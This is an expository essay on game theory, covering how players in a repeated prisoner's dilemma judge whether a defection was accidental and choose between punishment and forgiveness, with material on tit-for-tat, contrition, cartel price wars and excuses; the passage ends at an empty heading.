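# Accident or Intent: How Players Judge a Defection and Decide Whether to Punish or Forgive

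## The problem: was the defection meant?

People, firms and states that deal with one another repeatedly will sooner or later do one another harm. A supplier delivers late, or a patrol strays across a border. The injured party then has to judge whether the other side meant it and decide whether to punish or forgive it. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet over many rounds and each time choose either to cooperate or to defect, which benefits the defector at the partner's expense. Intent is hard to judge because a player who wanted to cooperate sometimes defects by mistake, and the partner sees only the defection.

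### A salvo during a truce

The usual illustration comes from the trenches of the First World War. Owen Rutter printed it in 1934 in a history of a battalion of the Royal Sussex Regiment, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod made it well known in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). A British officer was having tea with A Company when he heard shouting and went out to look. His own men and the Saxon soldiers opposite were standing on their parapets, the banks in front of the trenches. A salvo of shells arrived but did no damage, and both sides took cover. The British began swearing at the Germans, and then one German climbed back onto his parapet and shouted that his side was very sorry and hoped no one was hurt. He blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

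Truces like this one were common. Under a system soldiers called "live and let live", they held their fire or shot to miss as long as the enemy did the same. *Christmas Truce*, an encyclopedia article in 1914-1918-online, places the system in several sectors and periods of the war and treats it as a form of disobedience to command. The men had good reason to protect it. Axelrod reports that when one side went beyond what the other would accept, the injured side commonly retaliated two or three times over. One British soldier wrote that his unit seldom used its rifle grenades because three came back for each one it sent. If the British had taken the salvo for a deliberate breach, the quiet on that stretch of line could easily have ended.

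In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, the computer scientists Au and Nau (2006), who use the story to motivate a game-playing program, point to the German infantry's past behaviour as a reason to believe the man. The British had watched these men keep the peace and had ample evidence that they wanted it. The Saxons were also standing in the open when the shells came, a poor position from which to start a fight. Artillery was much less exposed to reprisals than infantry and so, as Axelrod notes, had less of a stake in the truce; infantrymen would greet a new artillery observer with the hope that he was "not going to start trouble". British troops also thought Saxons easier-going than Prussians, which made it plausible that the Prussians were to blame.

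All this rests on one anecdote, told from one side and published sixteen years after the war. The officer's account, as Axelrod quotes it, ends with the shout. Au and Nau write that the apology prevented retaliation, which is likely but isn't in the quoted account. Axelrod is more interested in the apology's tone, which he thinks went well beyond an effort to avoid reprisal and expressed moral regret for a breach of trust.

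### The game and its errors

Axelrod's larger claim is that the quiet sectors were a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs he uses, which most later work has kept, are these (the row player's points come first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so it is always the better choice in a single round. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The definition of a prisoner's dilemma also requires that players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. These payoffs meet that condition, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5.

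Repeating the game changes what a sensible player can do, provided that nobody knows which round is the last. If both players know, Axelrod explains, they will defect in the last round because their choices can't affect any later round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With no known end, a player can make cooperation in the next round depend on what the partner does in this one. Tit-for-tat, the simplest such strategy, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

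Whether the trenches fit the payoff table is disputed. Axelrod argued that a battalion gained by weakening the enemy opposite, whether or not that enemy was shooting back, because this improved its chances in the next big battle. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2010), in *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years in my criticism of Axelrod's Evolution of Cooperation*, denies that this was a prisoner's dilemma. Gowa had criticised Axelrod long before him. A reader of Gelman's blog replied that he had ignored the repetition, but that seems to miss the point, which concerns the payoffs in a single round. If a soldier gained nothing by shooting at a quiet enemy, then it made sense to hold fire even without the threat of reprisal. Whatever the payoffs were, the British still had to judge whether the stray salvo was meant.

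Errors come in two forms. In an execution error, a player chooses one move but the opposite one happens, and the payoffs depend on the move that happens. If both players choose to cooperate and an error flips one player's move, that player gets 5 and the victim gets 0 instead of 3. Because the player whose move flipped gains from the error, the victim has one reason to doubt that it was an accident. In a perception error, the partner's move goes through as chosen but the other player sees it wrongly. If both cooperated, both still get 3, but one believes that her partner defected. She can discover this mistake if she can check her own payoff. After an execution error, she can confirm the loss from her payoff but not whether her partner intended it. The error rate, written ε, is the probability that an intended move flips into its opposite. In the 2005 computer tournament that Au and Nau entered,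 which had execution errors but no perception errors, ε was 0.1.

Au and Nau add in a footnote that the literature is ambiguous about whether either player knows that an error has occurred. In their own version, neither player can tell whether either move was carried out as chosen. This matters for apologies. Rutter's German knew what had happened, but a player who believes she cooperated sees nothing to apologize for and will take her partner's reprisal for an unprovoked attack.

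Intention is the move a player chose, and the outcome is what followed from it. A player may do harm without intending it, or intend harm and do none, as when shells fired to kill miss. The salvo hurt nobody, but the British still swore at the Germans, so the damage was not what angered them. People do not always separate intention from outcome so well. *Feeling Responsible* (Ferguson, 2024) starts from Adam Smith, who thought it self-evident that people deserve blame only for what they are responsible for. Smith also noticed that we do not always feel this way. We blame a bad intention less when it fails, and blame people more than their motives deserve when things turn out badly.

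Whether the defection was meant also depends on who counts as the player. The Prussian gunners presumably meant to fire. If the player is "the Germans", one part of it did what another had not chosen, which is close to an execution error. If the player is the Saxon infantry, the salvo was not its move at all. Axelrod takes the battalion as the typical player partly because it was large enough for the enemy to hold it accountable for whatever came from its ground. By that rule, the Saxons would be accountable for the salvo.

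The victim of a defection needs to know whether the partner meant it, whether the partner regrets it, and whether it will happen again. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The Saxons had not meant the salvo and were sorry about it, but they did not command the guns and could promise nothing about the next one. Later in the war, the British high command ordered a stream of raids on enemy trenches. The raids were clearly deliberate, but Axelrod writes that the men attacked did not know whether a raid was isolated or the first of a series.

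### The odds that it was an accident

The question of intent has a simple probabilistic core. Let μ be the probability, before the move, that the partner intends to cooperate. A defection can then come about in two ways. The partner intended to cooperate and an error flipped the move, which has probability με; or the partner intended to defect and the move went through, which has probability (1−μ)(1−ε). Bayes' rule gives the share of defections that are accidents:

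P(accident | defection) = με / (με + (1−μ)(1−ε))

This is the calculation that Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, place at the base of a program that infers its partner's intentions. With ε at 0.1, a thousand rounds would on average look like this:

| Prior μ | Accidental defections | Deliberate defections | P(accident given defection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 9 | 0.92 |
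| 0.9 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 180 | 0.31 |

At the same error rate, the same defection is almost certainly an accident if it comes from the first partner and probably deliberate if it comes from the last. Even when a partner intends to cooperate four times in five, which sounds fairly trustworthy, more than two thirds of their defections are deliberate.

An accident is the more likely explanation when με exceeds (1−μ)(1−ε), which simplifies to μ > 1−ε. In other words, the probability that the partner intends to defect must be lower than the error rate. The rarer accidents are, the better the record a partner needs for an accident to be the more likely explanation. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a defection by even the partner with μ = 0.99 is as likely to be intended as accidental. Frequent accidents make innocent explanations easier to accept, but they also make it easier to pass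 off a deliberate defection as a mistake.

Suppose that before the salvo the British put the odds at 99 to 1 that the Saxons meant to keep the peace. One defection at ε = 0.1 divides those odds by nine, leaving 11 to 1. The odds are still high because the long quiet spell had made the British so confident beforehand. A battalion that had arrived in the line the day before, with no experience of the Saxons and no word from the unit it relieved, would have started with much lower odds. In practice, outgoing units briefed their successors on the local understandings, so a newcomer could inherit a prior.

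The calculation assumes that the victim knows ε, that errors are equally likely in either direction and independent of what the partner wants, and that μ sums up everything she knows. Real victims have to guess at all of this, and they may learn more afterwards. Au and Nau's program, for example, which automates this kind of judgement, waits a few rounds to check whether the odd behaviour persists. The formula also leaves out messages such as the German's shout, which are further evidence of an accident only if a partner who defected by accident is more likely to send them than one who defected on purpose.

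Even a correct estimate of the probability that a defection was accidental does not settle how to respond. In the one-step case, Mahadew and Shock's agent forgives when this probability is above a break-even point, which they call a forgiveness condition, and retaliates when it is below. But a player who is 92 per cent sure of an accident may still have reason to punish, because if a good record always earns forgiveness, a partner can build one up and then exploit it. A player who is certain that the defection was deliberate may also have reason to let it go, because retaliation can provoke further retaliation and end up doing more harm than the original defection. The best response depends on how much harm each mistake would do, how long the relationship is likely to last, and what the partner will learn from the response. Strategies for games with errors differ largely in how they weigh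 these factors.

### Regret, guilt and remorse

The German on the parapet said he was sorry, which can mean several feelings. Regret is the broadest, a wish that things had gone otherwise, and guilt is narrower. In the sense of regret that Ferguson takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, anyone can feel it about almost anything. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2008) asked fifty people to imagine leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor, so that in the night either they or their mother tripped and broke a foot. Ratings of regret on a scale from 0 to 10 hardly differed (6.3 for one's own foot, 7.2 for the mother's), while guilt rose from 5.3 to 7.8. In a second study, about a bicycle left unlocked and stolen, the wish to apologise averaged 2.0 out of 5 for one's own bicycle and 4.6 for the mother's. The groups were small,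 mostly recruited around a university campus, and imagined only minor mishaps, but the pattern fits ordinary usage.

Remorse is regret for having wronged someone, and an accidental defector may have wronged no one. Williams gives the example of a lorry driver who injures a child through no fault of his own and feels something that a bystander does not. Williams called this agent-regret. The Saxon had not fired anything, so his case comes closest to what Ferguson calls social-regret, felt over harm done by people to whom one is tied. Morton, in *Cousins of Regret*, doubts that the differences between such emotions are very deep, and a victim listening to a shouted apology is unlikely to distinguish them. But a partner who offers both an excuse and remorse is denying the wrong and admitting it at once, which gives the victim conflicting evidence about intent unless the fault was carelessness.

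### What the evidence can test

Researchers can use game theory to work out which responses benefit a player at a given error rate and when to believe a self-interested partner's excuse, but not to show that people behave accordingly. In a computer simulation, the researcher knows the true intention behind every move and can score a program's guesses against it, though the opponents are only those that somebody thought to write. One-shot experiments isolate intention by letting chance overrule a player's choice, but they remove the record of past moves from which a real victim would judge. Repeated laboratory games restore that record, but they make cause and effect hard to separate because each player's past conduct has shaped the partner's.

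Apology experiments hold the offence fixed and vary what the offender says or gives up, which is the cleanest way to learn whether a show of remorse affects the victim. Surveys and real disputes have the stakes that laboratories lack, but the offender's true intention usually can't be checked, as with the Prussian guns. An experimenter can replay an identical history to a language-model agent with one sentence changed, whereas a human partner would remember the first run. The results hold for the models and prompts tested, but may not carry over to people.

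## What game theory says about punishing a possible accident

### How one error becomes a feud

A player who uses tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move and takes no account of why the partner made it. Suppose Ann and Ben both play this way and have cooperated for some time when an execution error flips one of Ann's moves. With Axelrod's payoffs, the game continues like this:

| Round | Ann | Ben | Ann's points | Ben's points |
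|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by accident | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3 Ben copies Ann's defection while Ann copies Ben's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, each only in reply to the other's defection. They average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

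Only another error can end the alternation. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, both players go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until a further error starts the alternation again. The two kinds of error are equally likely, so in the long run the pair spend half their rounds alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection. Their average payoff per round is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the general formula, the mean of the four payoffs, in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) find the same equal split between the four outcomes in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that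 two players who tossed a coin every round would get the same average.

In a long enough game, the result is 2.25 whether players make one error in ten moves or one in a million, because rarer errors take longer to occur but their effects also last longer. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even when noise is arbitrarily low. Short games are safer. At one error in a thousand moves, about four pairs in five would get through a hundred rounds without an error.

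### Forgiving a fixed share of defections

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. In generous tit-for-tat, the version that Nowak and Sigmund made famous in 1992, a player always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with some probability q after the partner defects. Researchers often call q the player's forgiveness, as in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), but the word covers two things. A strategy is lenient if it does not punish a first defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after a breakdown. Tit-for-tat is never lenient, though it returns to cooperation once the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat is lenient some of the time, which ends the feud. If q is 1/3, an accident leads to two reprisals on average, because each reprisal has a one in three chance of not happening.

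More generosity would end feuds sooner, but it also reduces the penalty for defecting. The payoffs are T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two kinds of exploiter limit how large q can be.

A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R, or 2 points. In the next round, her partner punishes her with probability 1 − q, in which case she gets S instead of R and loses 3 points. Defecting gives her no net gain on average as long as (1 − q)(R − S) is at least T − R, so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

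The other player defects in every round. He gets T when the generous player forgives him and P when she does not, so his average is qT + (1 − q)P. This is at most R as long as q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2.

A generous player has to deter both, so the limit is the smaller of the two:

q ≤ min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

For Axelrod's payoffs, the highest probability of forgiveness that still deters defection is 1/3. This limit assumes that errors are rare and the relationship will last a long time. If each round has only a probability w of being followed by another, the punishment may never come, so players who expect to part soon must forgive less often to deter defection. The limit for deterring a one-time defector falls to 1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S)), which is about 0.26 at w = 0.9. Below w = 2/3, even certain punishment does not deter a one-time defector.

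This calculation doesn't include intent. A generous player forgives a third of all defections at random, whatever the cause, whether they come from a partner who has cooperated for twenty years or from someone who has never cooperated. The limit on q ensures that nobody gains by defecting on purpose. Molander wrote that such generosity need not expose a player to exploitation, which is true when the partner responds to incentives. But against someone who always defects, the generous player averages 0.67 points a round, while a player who always retaliated would get 1.

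*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies* (2015) describes how Nowak and Sigmund tested the idea on a simulated population. They took 99 strategies with random probabilities of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected, added one close to tit-for-tat, and let the strategies that scored better spread. The near copy of tit-for-tat became common at first, but generous tit-for-tat then replaced it and drove out all the others. The 2015 paper proves a similar result for a population of three strategies, but only for some starting mixtures.

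### Standing and contrition

Generous strategies end a feud only by chance. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a more exact remedy in 1986, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd developed it in 1989. It depends on a record of each player's standing, which can be good or bad. Under the rules as Boerlijst and his colleagues describe them, a player who cooperates is in good standing. A player who defects falls into bad standing unless the defection was a justified reprisal, meaning that she was in good standing and her partner was not. A player using contrite tit-for-tat cooperates except when such a reprisal is justified.

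Ann's accident now plays out differently. In round 2 her move flips to defection, so she gets 5 points, Ben gets 0, and she falls into bad standing. In round 3 Ben defects, which he can do without losing his good standing. Ann cooperates because she is in bad standing, gets 0, and recovers her good standing. In round 4 both cooperate. Each has earned 5 points over rounds 2 and 3, so the punishment has also repaid Ben.

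Accepting the punishment is in Ann's interest. If she defected again in round 3, she would get 1 instead of 0, but she would still be in bad standing and would have to accept the 0 in round 4 instead of getting 3 from renewed cooperation. Defecting deliberately would also leave her worse off, since she would gain 2 points and then lose 3.

Ben doesn't have to decide whether Ann defected on purpose. He punishes every unjustified defection once, and what happens next depends on her response, whatever her motive was. Her accepting the punishment therefore tells him little about her intentions. Boerlijst and colleagues compare contrite tit-for-tat with the biologist Richard Dawkins's "Remorseful Prober", a strategy that occasionally defects on purpose and then accepts the reprisal. Contrition in this sense describes how a player behaves after defecting, and it doesn't require remorse.

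Standing also depends on information that recent moves may not contain. In a long run of alternating defections, the two players' recent moves look alike, and the only difference is who started it. Boerlijst and colleagues note that if the run began further back than the players can remember, they cannot tell who is in the wrong. They need a separate record that both agree on. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a rule that corrects execution errors without such a record. The rule combines tit-for-tat with its opposite and resists repeated exploitation.

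### When the players disagree about what happened

Agreement about the past is what a perception error destroys. Suppose that Ann and Ben both play contrite tit-for-tat and both cooperate, but Ann sees Ben defect:

| Round | Ann | Ben | What Ann believes | What Ben believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | Ben wronged her | All is well |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | Her reprisal was justified | Ann wronged him |
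| 3 | cooperates | defects | Ben wronged her again | His reprisal was justified |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | Her reprisal was justified | Ann wronged him again |

Each player has followed the rules, believes their own record is clean, and sees a partner who offends, accepts punishment and then offends again. They alternate defections as two tit-for-tat players would, and each averages 2.5 points a round.

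The same thing happens after an execution error if the player who made it does not notice. Boyd and Mathew (2021), who study how reciprocity evolves, class such mistakes as perception errors and reserve the term "execution error" for mistakes that the player notices. They give good reasons to think that disagreements are common. Contracts leave many details unspecified, a helper often cannot tell what help is worth to the person who receives it, and people tend to interpret both facts and obligations in their own favour. But they note that nobody has measured how often perception errors occur.

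Boyd and Mathew's own remedy is to bring in a third party. A player who sees an unjustified defection calls an arbitrator, and both players accept the ruling on who is in good standing. If the arbitrator finds against the defector, she cooperates while her partner punishes her once. If the arbitrator wrongly clears her, the complainant falls into bad standing and takes the punishment instead. In both cases cooperation resumes a round later, because the players agree on who should be punished. Arbitrators still have to be right fairly often, or defectors would escape too often. When the benefit from cooperation is three times its cost, Boyd and Mathew find that arbitrators need to be right about 80 per cent of the time if errors are common. If errors are rare, they need to be right about 75 per cent of the time for a player who calls the arbitrator to do better than one who lets every defection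 pass.

Win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, repairs both kinds of error without a record or arbitrator. A player who uses it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. If both players use it and Ann defects by accident, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. If Ann instead wrongly believes that Ben defected, she defects in the next round, both defect in the one after that, and then both cooperate again.

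The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates in every other round with a partner who always defects. The partner gets 5 and 1 by turns, an average of 3, which is as much as he would get from mutual cooperation. If there is any chance that the game will end, he does slightly better, because the 5 comes first. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the strategy is stable only if T + wP is less than R + wR, and Axelrod's payoffs fall just short of this for every w below 1. Boerlijst and colleagues fix the problem with a variant they call Prudent Pavlov, in which two rounds of mutual defection follow a mistake instead of one. At Axelrod's payoffs it is stable once w exceeds about 0.62, and it also corrects perception errors. However, the pair loses 9 points in total after each accident, compared with 2 under contrite tit-for-tat.

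### Punishing someone everyone knows to be innocent

In many relationships, players cannot see a partner's move, only results that also depend on chance. The standard model is the cartel in Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms agree to limit production to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price also depends on demand, which varies at random. A low price may therefore mean that a firm cheated or only that demand was low.

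The firms can still sustain the agreement with a trigger. They hold back production as long as the price stays above a certain level. If it falls below that level, they fight a price war, all producing freely for a set number of periods, and then return to the agreement. If the price war is long enough, no firm gains by cheating, so none does.

Since nobody cheats, every low price comes from weak demand, and every firm can work this out. In the formula from the previous section, the prior probability μ that the partner intends to cooperate is 1, so the probability that a bad outcome was an accident is also 1. The firms still start a price war. If they excused low prices as accidents, each firm could overproduce and use the same excuse, and it would soon no longer be true that nobody cheats.

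A punishment strong enough to deter cheating also takes points from honest players. Suppose two partners cannot see each other's moves. A bad signal appears with probability p if both cooperate and with a higher probability r if one of them cheats. Cheating brings 2 extra points, and each player loses a total of L points in the punishment that follows a bad signal. Cheating raises the chance of punishment by r − p, so it brings no net gain if (r − p)L is at least 2. The mildest punishment that works is therefore L = 2/(r − p). Two honest players still trigger it with probability p in every round, and each loses 2p/(r − p) points on average as a result.

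If a bad signal follows honest play with probability p = 0.1 and cheating with probability r = 0.9, honest players lose 0.25 points a round and average 2.75. If r is only 0.3, they lose a full point a round, and each bad signal has to set off about ten rounds of mutual defection. More patient players don't lose any less. The loss depends on how much more often the signal follows cheating than honest play, so only better evidence can reduce it.

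Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti later showed (1986) that in the best arrangement for such a cartel, the firms respond to each signal by either restarting the best possible equilibrium or starting the worst one. Pearce, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that it is more efficient to punish rarely and harshly. Firms could punish a wider range of prices more gently, but that range would include many prices that are weak evidence of cheating, so more innocent slumps would set off a price war. In games with a fixed deadline, by contrast, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, get good results from retaliation that lasts for a set share of the remaining time, after which the players return to the cooperative plan whatever happened in between.

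Punishment in these models involves no blame. A firm joins the price war because its rivals are flooding the market and it would lose money by holding back alone. Strict liability is a rough legal parallel, since a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that no reasonable care would have prevented. One objection is that the firms would gain as a group by skipping the war, so if they could meet after a slump, they would be tempted to agree to skip it. If they expected to do so, the threat of a price war would no longer deter cheating. Green and Porter's equilibrium guarantees only that no single firm gains by deviating alone.

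The price war hurts every firm because a low price does not show which firm, if any, overproduced. When players know who defected, as in contrite tit-for-tat, the punishment can transfer points from the offender to the victim, so far fewer points are lost overall.

### When intentions are visible

In theory, accidents almost stop being a problem if each player can see what the other meant to do. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2013) reports an experiment in which errors changed some moves but players could see every intended move.

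With an error rate of 0.1 and Axelrod's payoffs for the moves that actually happen, two players who both mean to cooperate expect an average of 2.89 each. If one means to defect and the other means to cooperate, the first expects 4.41 and the second 0.41. If both mean to defect, each expects 1.29. These average payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma, in which the players choose intentions and see each other's choices correctly. Any strategy that sustains cooperation in a game without errors will also work here, as long as it responds to intentions and the players are patient enough.

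In the best equilibrium, players therefore ignore outcomes. Both intend to cooperate in every round, leave accidents unpunished, and threaten to punish only deliberate defection, which never happens. They cooperate as fully as they would in a game without errors and lose only the points that accidents take away. Punishing an accident would waste points and deter nobody, because the partner already knows that a deliberate defection would be seen. In the hidden-move example, p is zero if the signal is a visible intention to defect, so deterrence loses no points.

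The averages below follow from the rules and payoffs given so far, for two players who use the same strategy and face only execution errors that both of them notice:

| Strategy | Average at ε = 0.01 | Average at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| Punish only visible intent | 2.99 | 2.89 |

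When errors are rare, a player with a good repair strategy gains almost nothing from knowing the partner's intentions. When one move in ten is an error, this knowledge adds 0.08 points a round over contrite tit-for-tat and 0.15 over generous tit-for-tat. The gain would be much larger if players disagreed about which moves were made. Players may also have partial evidence of intentions, stronger or weaker, such as excuses and apologies.

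### Which forgiving strategies last

A strategy that does well against its own kind may still lose ground when others appear, often through what Boyd and Mathew call indirect invasion. Players who always cooperate can spread among generous tit-for-tat players because nobody there exploits them, so they do at least as well as the generous players. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them, and cooperation may collapse. Players who always cooperate cannot spread this way among contrite tit-for-tat players who know when they have erred, because a player who fails to punish an unjustified defection gives up the points that the reprisal would have brought.

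Boerlijst and colleagues tested this by simulation. They started with a population that always defected, added random mutants, and let strategies spread according to their scores, with an error rate of 0.001. Of 100 runs with T raised to 5.5, 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a close relative. The other 21 ended with versions of a strategy they named Remorse, under which a player cooperates only if she was in bad standing or both players cooperated in the last round. With T lowered to 3.5, 71 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or a relative, 20 ended with win-stay, lose-shift or a relative, and 9 ended in alternation between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These conditions favoured contrition, because all the errors were execution errors and every player knew everyone's standing.

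In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2018) asked which strategies can repel any invasion up to a certain size, whatever mixture of other strategies the invaders use. They proved that no unforgiving strategy can do this when players are very patient and errors are very rare, because two unforgiving players will sooner or later suffer an error and never recover, while forgiving players will. This rules out always defecting, and also "grim", which punishes a single defection forever. They also proved that win-stay, lose-shift can be robust in this way, though not with Axelrod's payoffs, under which it is not stable. They note that laboratory experiments have given win-stay, lose-shift little support.

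Win-stay, lose-shift no longer corrects errors if the players take turns instead of moving at the same time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared all 26 strategies that need at most two internal states, with an error rate of 0.05 and players who did not notice their own mistakes. The most successful strategy, Forgiver, punishes a defection once and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected a second time. When the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, 77 per cent of 10,000 random starting populations ended in a mixture in which Forgiver made up more than four fifths of the players, and most of the rest ended with grim. When the benefit was only twice the cost, 33 per cent ended in the Forgiver mixture and 52 per cent with grim.

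Forgiver did not win alone, and a population of only Forgivers can be invaded by players who always cooperate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* similarly reports that when players take turns, make errors and remember only one round, cooperative strategies are never fully evolutionarily stable, and those that form an equilibrium must randomize some of their responses. The case for forgiveness is strong, but no single forgiving strategy wins in every setting.

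### What the players have to know about errors

Almost all of these results assume that errors occur independently at a fixed rate, and equally often in both directions and for both players. Many also assume that errors are extremely rare, which simplifies the mathematics. For example, the cooperative equilibria in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* remain approximate equilibria when errors are vanishingly rare. Real error rates may be much higher, and even modest rates change the results. When one move in ten goes wrong, the limit on generosity at Axelrod's payoffs falls from a third to about a quarter, because errors sometimes cancel the punishment meant to deter defection. Forgiver can keep out players who always defect only if the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. This threshold rises from about 2.05 when ε is 0.01 to 2.6 when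 ε is 0.1.

Some strategies require players to know more than others. A player using contrite tit-for-tat doesn't need to know the error rate, but she has to know when she has made an error. A player using win-stay, lose-shift needs only her own reading of the last round, even if it is wrong. Members of a cartel need to know the most, because they can't decide how long a price war should last without knowing how often demand slumps on its own. They will have more price wars than they planned for if they underestimate how often it slumps, and their wars will be too short to deter cheating if they overestimate how clearly a low price indicates it.

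Anyone judging intent from a record also needs to know the error rate, which takes time to learn. Suppose accidents cause 10 defections in every 100 rounds and a partner deliberately adds 5 more. His victim would need roughly 250 to 300 rounds to distinguish him, at the usual standards of statistical confidence, from an honest partner who defects only by accident. A player who punishes every defection alike avoids this problem, because each extra defection loses the cheat more than it gains him, but she also punishes the honest partner for every accident.

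## Theory: when an excuse or apology can be believed

A player can ask whether a defection was an accident, but a partner who defected on purpose can say "my finger slipped" as easily as one whose finger did slip. If a partner means to cooperate in nine rounds out of ten, and one move in ten is reversed by accident, half of his defections are accidents. If he gives the excuse after every defection, his victim learns nothing from it, and the probability of an accident stays at one half. If he lies about only half of his deliberate defections and admits the rest, the excuse raises that probability to two thirds. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk because sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind anyone.

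### Accepting excuses as a policy

A victim may have reason to reject an excuse even when it is probably true. Scott Alexander (2010) argues this in *Eight Short Studies On Excuses* with a story about two players who have publicly committed to tit-for-tat. In the fifth round, one of them defects and says his finger slipped. The other wants to punish him anyway, since otherwise the offender could use the excuse whenever he felt like defecting. The offender offers to take extra care and says that if his finger slips again, the other may defect for many rounds in return. The victim doesn't believe the story but accepts the deal, because a reprisal would lose them both a round of cooperation. Afterwards he thinks he could have done no better once the defection had happened, but he wishes he had announced at the start that he would punish slips and deliberate defections equally.

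Alexander's general principle is that anyone who accepts an excuse commits himself to accepting all equally good excuses in future. Take again the partner who intends to defect in only one round in a hundred. With an error rate of 0.1, 92 per cent of his defections are accidents. If his victim therefore excuses them all, each deliberate defection brings him 2 extra points at no risk, which gives him a reason to defect more often. Once he intends to defect in one round in five, only 31 per cent are accidents, and her estimate is no longer right.

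Two of Alexander's other stories help show which excuses are equally good. A teacher says he will fail every late report. One student misses the deadline for her mother's funeral, and another misses it to watch an important football game. The teacher excuses the first student because few people will ever have an excuse that good, nobody will kill a parent to get one, and the threat of failure wouldn't have kept her from the funeral. The fan's excuse may be just as true, but almost anyone could find one about as good, such as a concert or a visiting brother. By this standard, "my finger slipped" is one of the worst excuses, since any player can offer it after any defection. The Saxon who blamed the Prussian artillery had a better one, because the British could see that his own men had been standing in the open.

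Alexander allows for exceptions, such as a secret pardon or one granted on condition that it is the last. He calls these "devil's bargains", because anyone who can predict that a player will agree to them can exploit that player.

Another weakness of the deal in the story is that it assumes the offender can prevent further slips by taking care. If he can't, and one move in ten still goes wrong, even an honest offender has only a 35 per cent chance of getting through the next ten rounds without another slip, and if he slips he suffers a long punishment for an accident. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, his chance is 90 per cent.

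On LessWrong, where Alexander posted the essay, one reader advised the victim to keep to tit-for-tat, since a partner who really slipped can accept a single reprisal and keep cooperating. Another objected that a partner equally committed to tit-for-tat would retaliate in turn. The advice works if the offender accepts punishment for his own mistakes, as in contrite tit-for-tat, but starts a feud if he doesn't.

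One reader, guessing what Thomas Schelling, the theorist of bargaining and threats, would do, recommended taking the deal and then having an identical "finger slip" several rounds later. The suggestion was partly a joke, but it would recover the victim's lost points, and the partner could hardly complain without discrediting his own excuse. Another reader proposed acting as though he had made any commitment he later wished he had made. A partner who understood this would know in advance that the finger excuse would fail. The reply was that outsiders can't verify such a vague commitment, and that a threat works best when everyone can see what triggers it.

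Even asking for an explanation may be risky. One comment on Alexander's essay quotes an account of a man called Mahmud Karim, who found that a member of a related lineage had carried off the palm trunks he had prepared for his roof. He raised a war party without first going to talk to the other lineage. The man turned out to have taken the trunks by mistake. According to the account, Karim's choice was still justified because, where no police or courts keep the peace, a lone emissary would have looked weak and a reputation for listening to excuses could invite more thefts.

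None of these players can tell a true excuse from a false one, though one proposal comes closer. A reader imagined a third student who missed the deadline because of a surprise concert, and who had told the teacher well in advance that he would do anything to see that band. Another reader proposed that the teacher accept his late report for only 75 per cent of the credit. A student who would do anything to see the band will take that offer, but one who was just lazy will think it a bad deal.

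### What an apology has to cost

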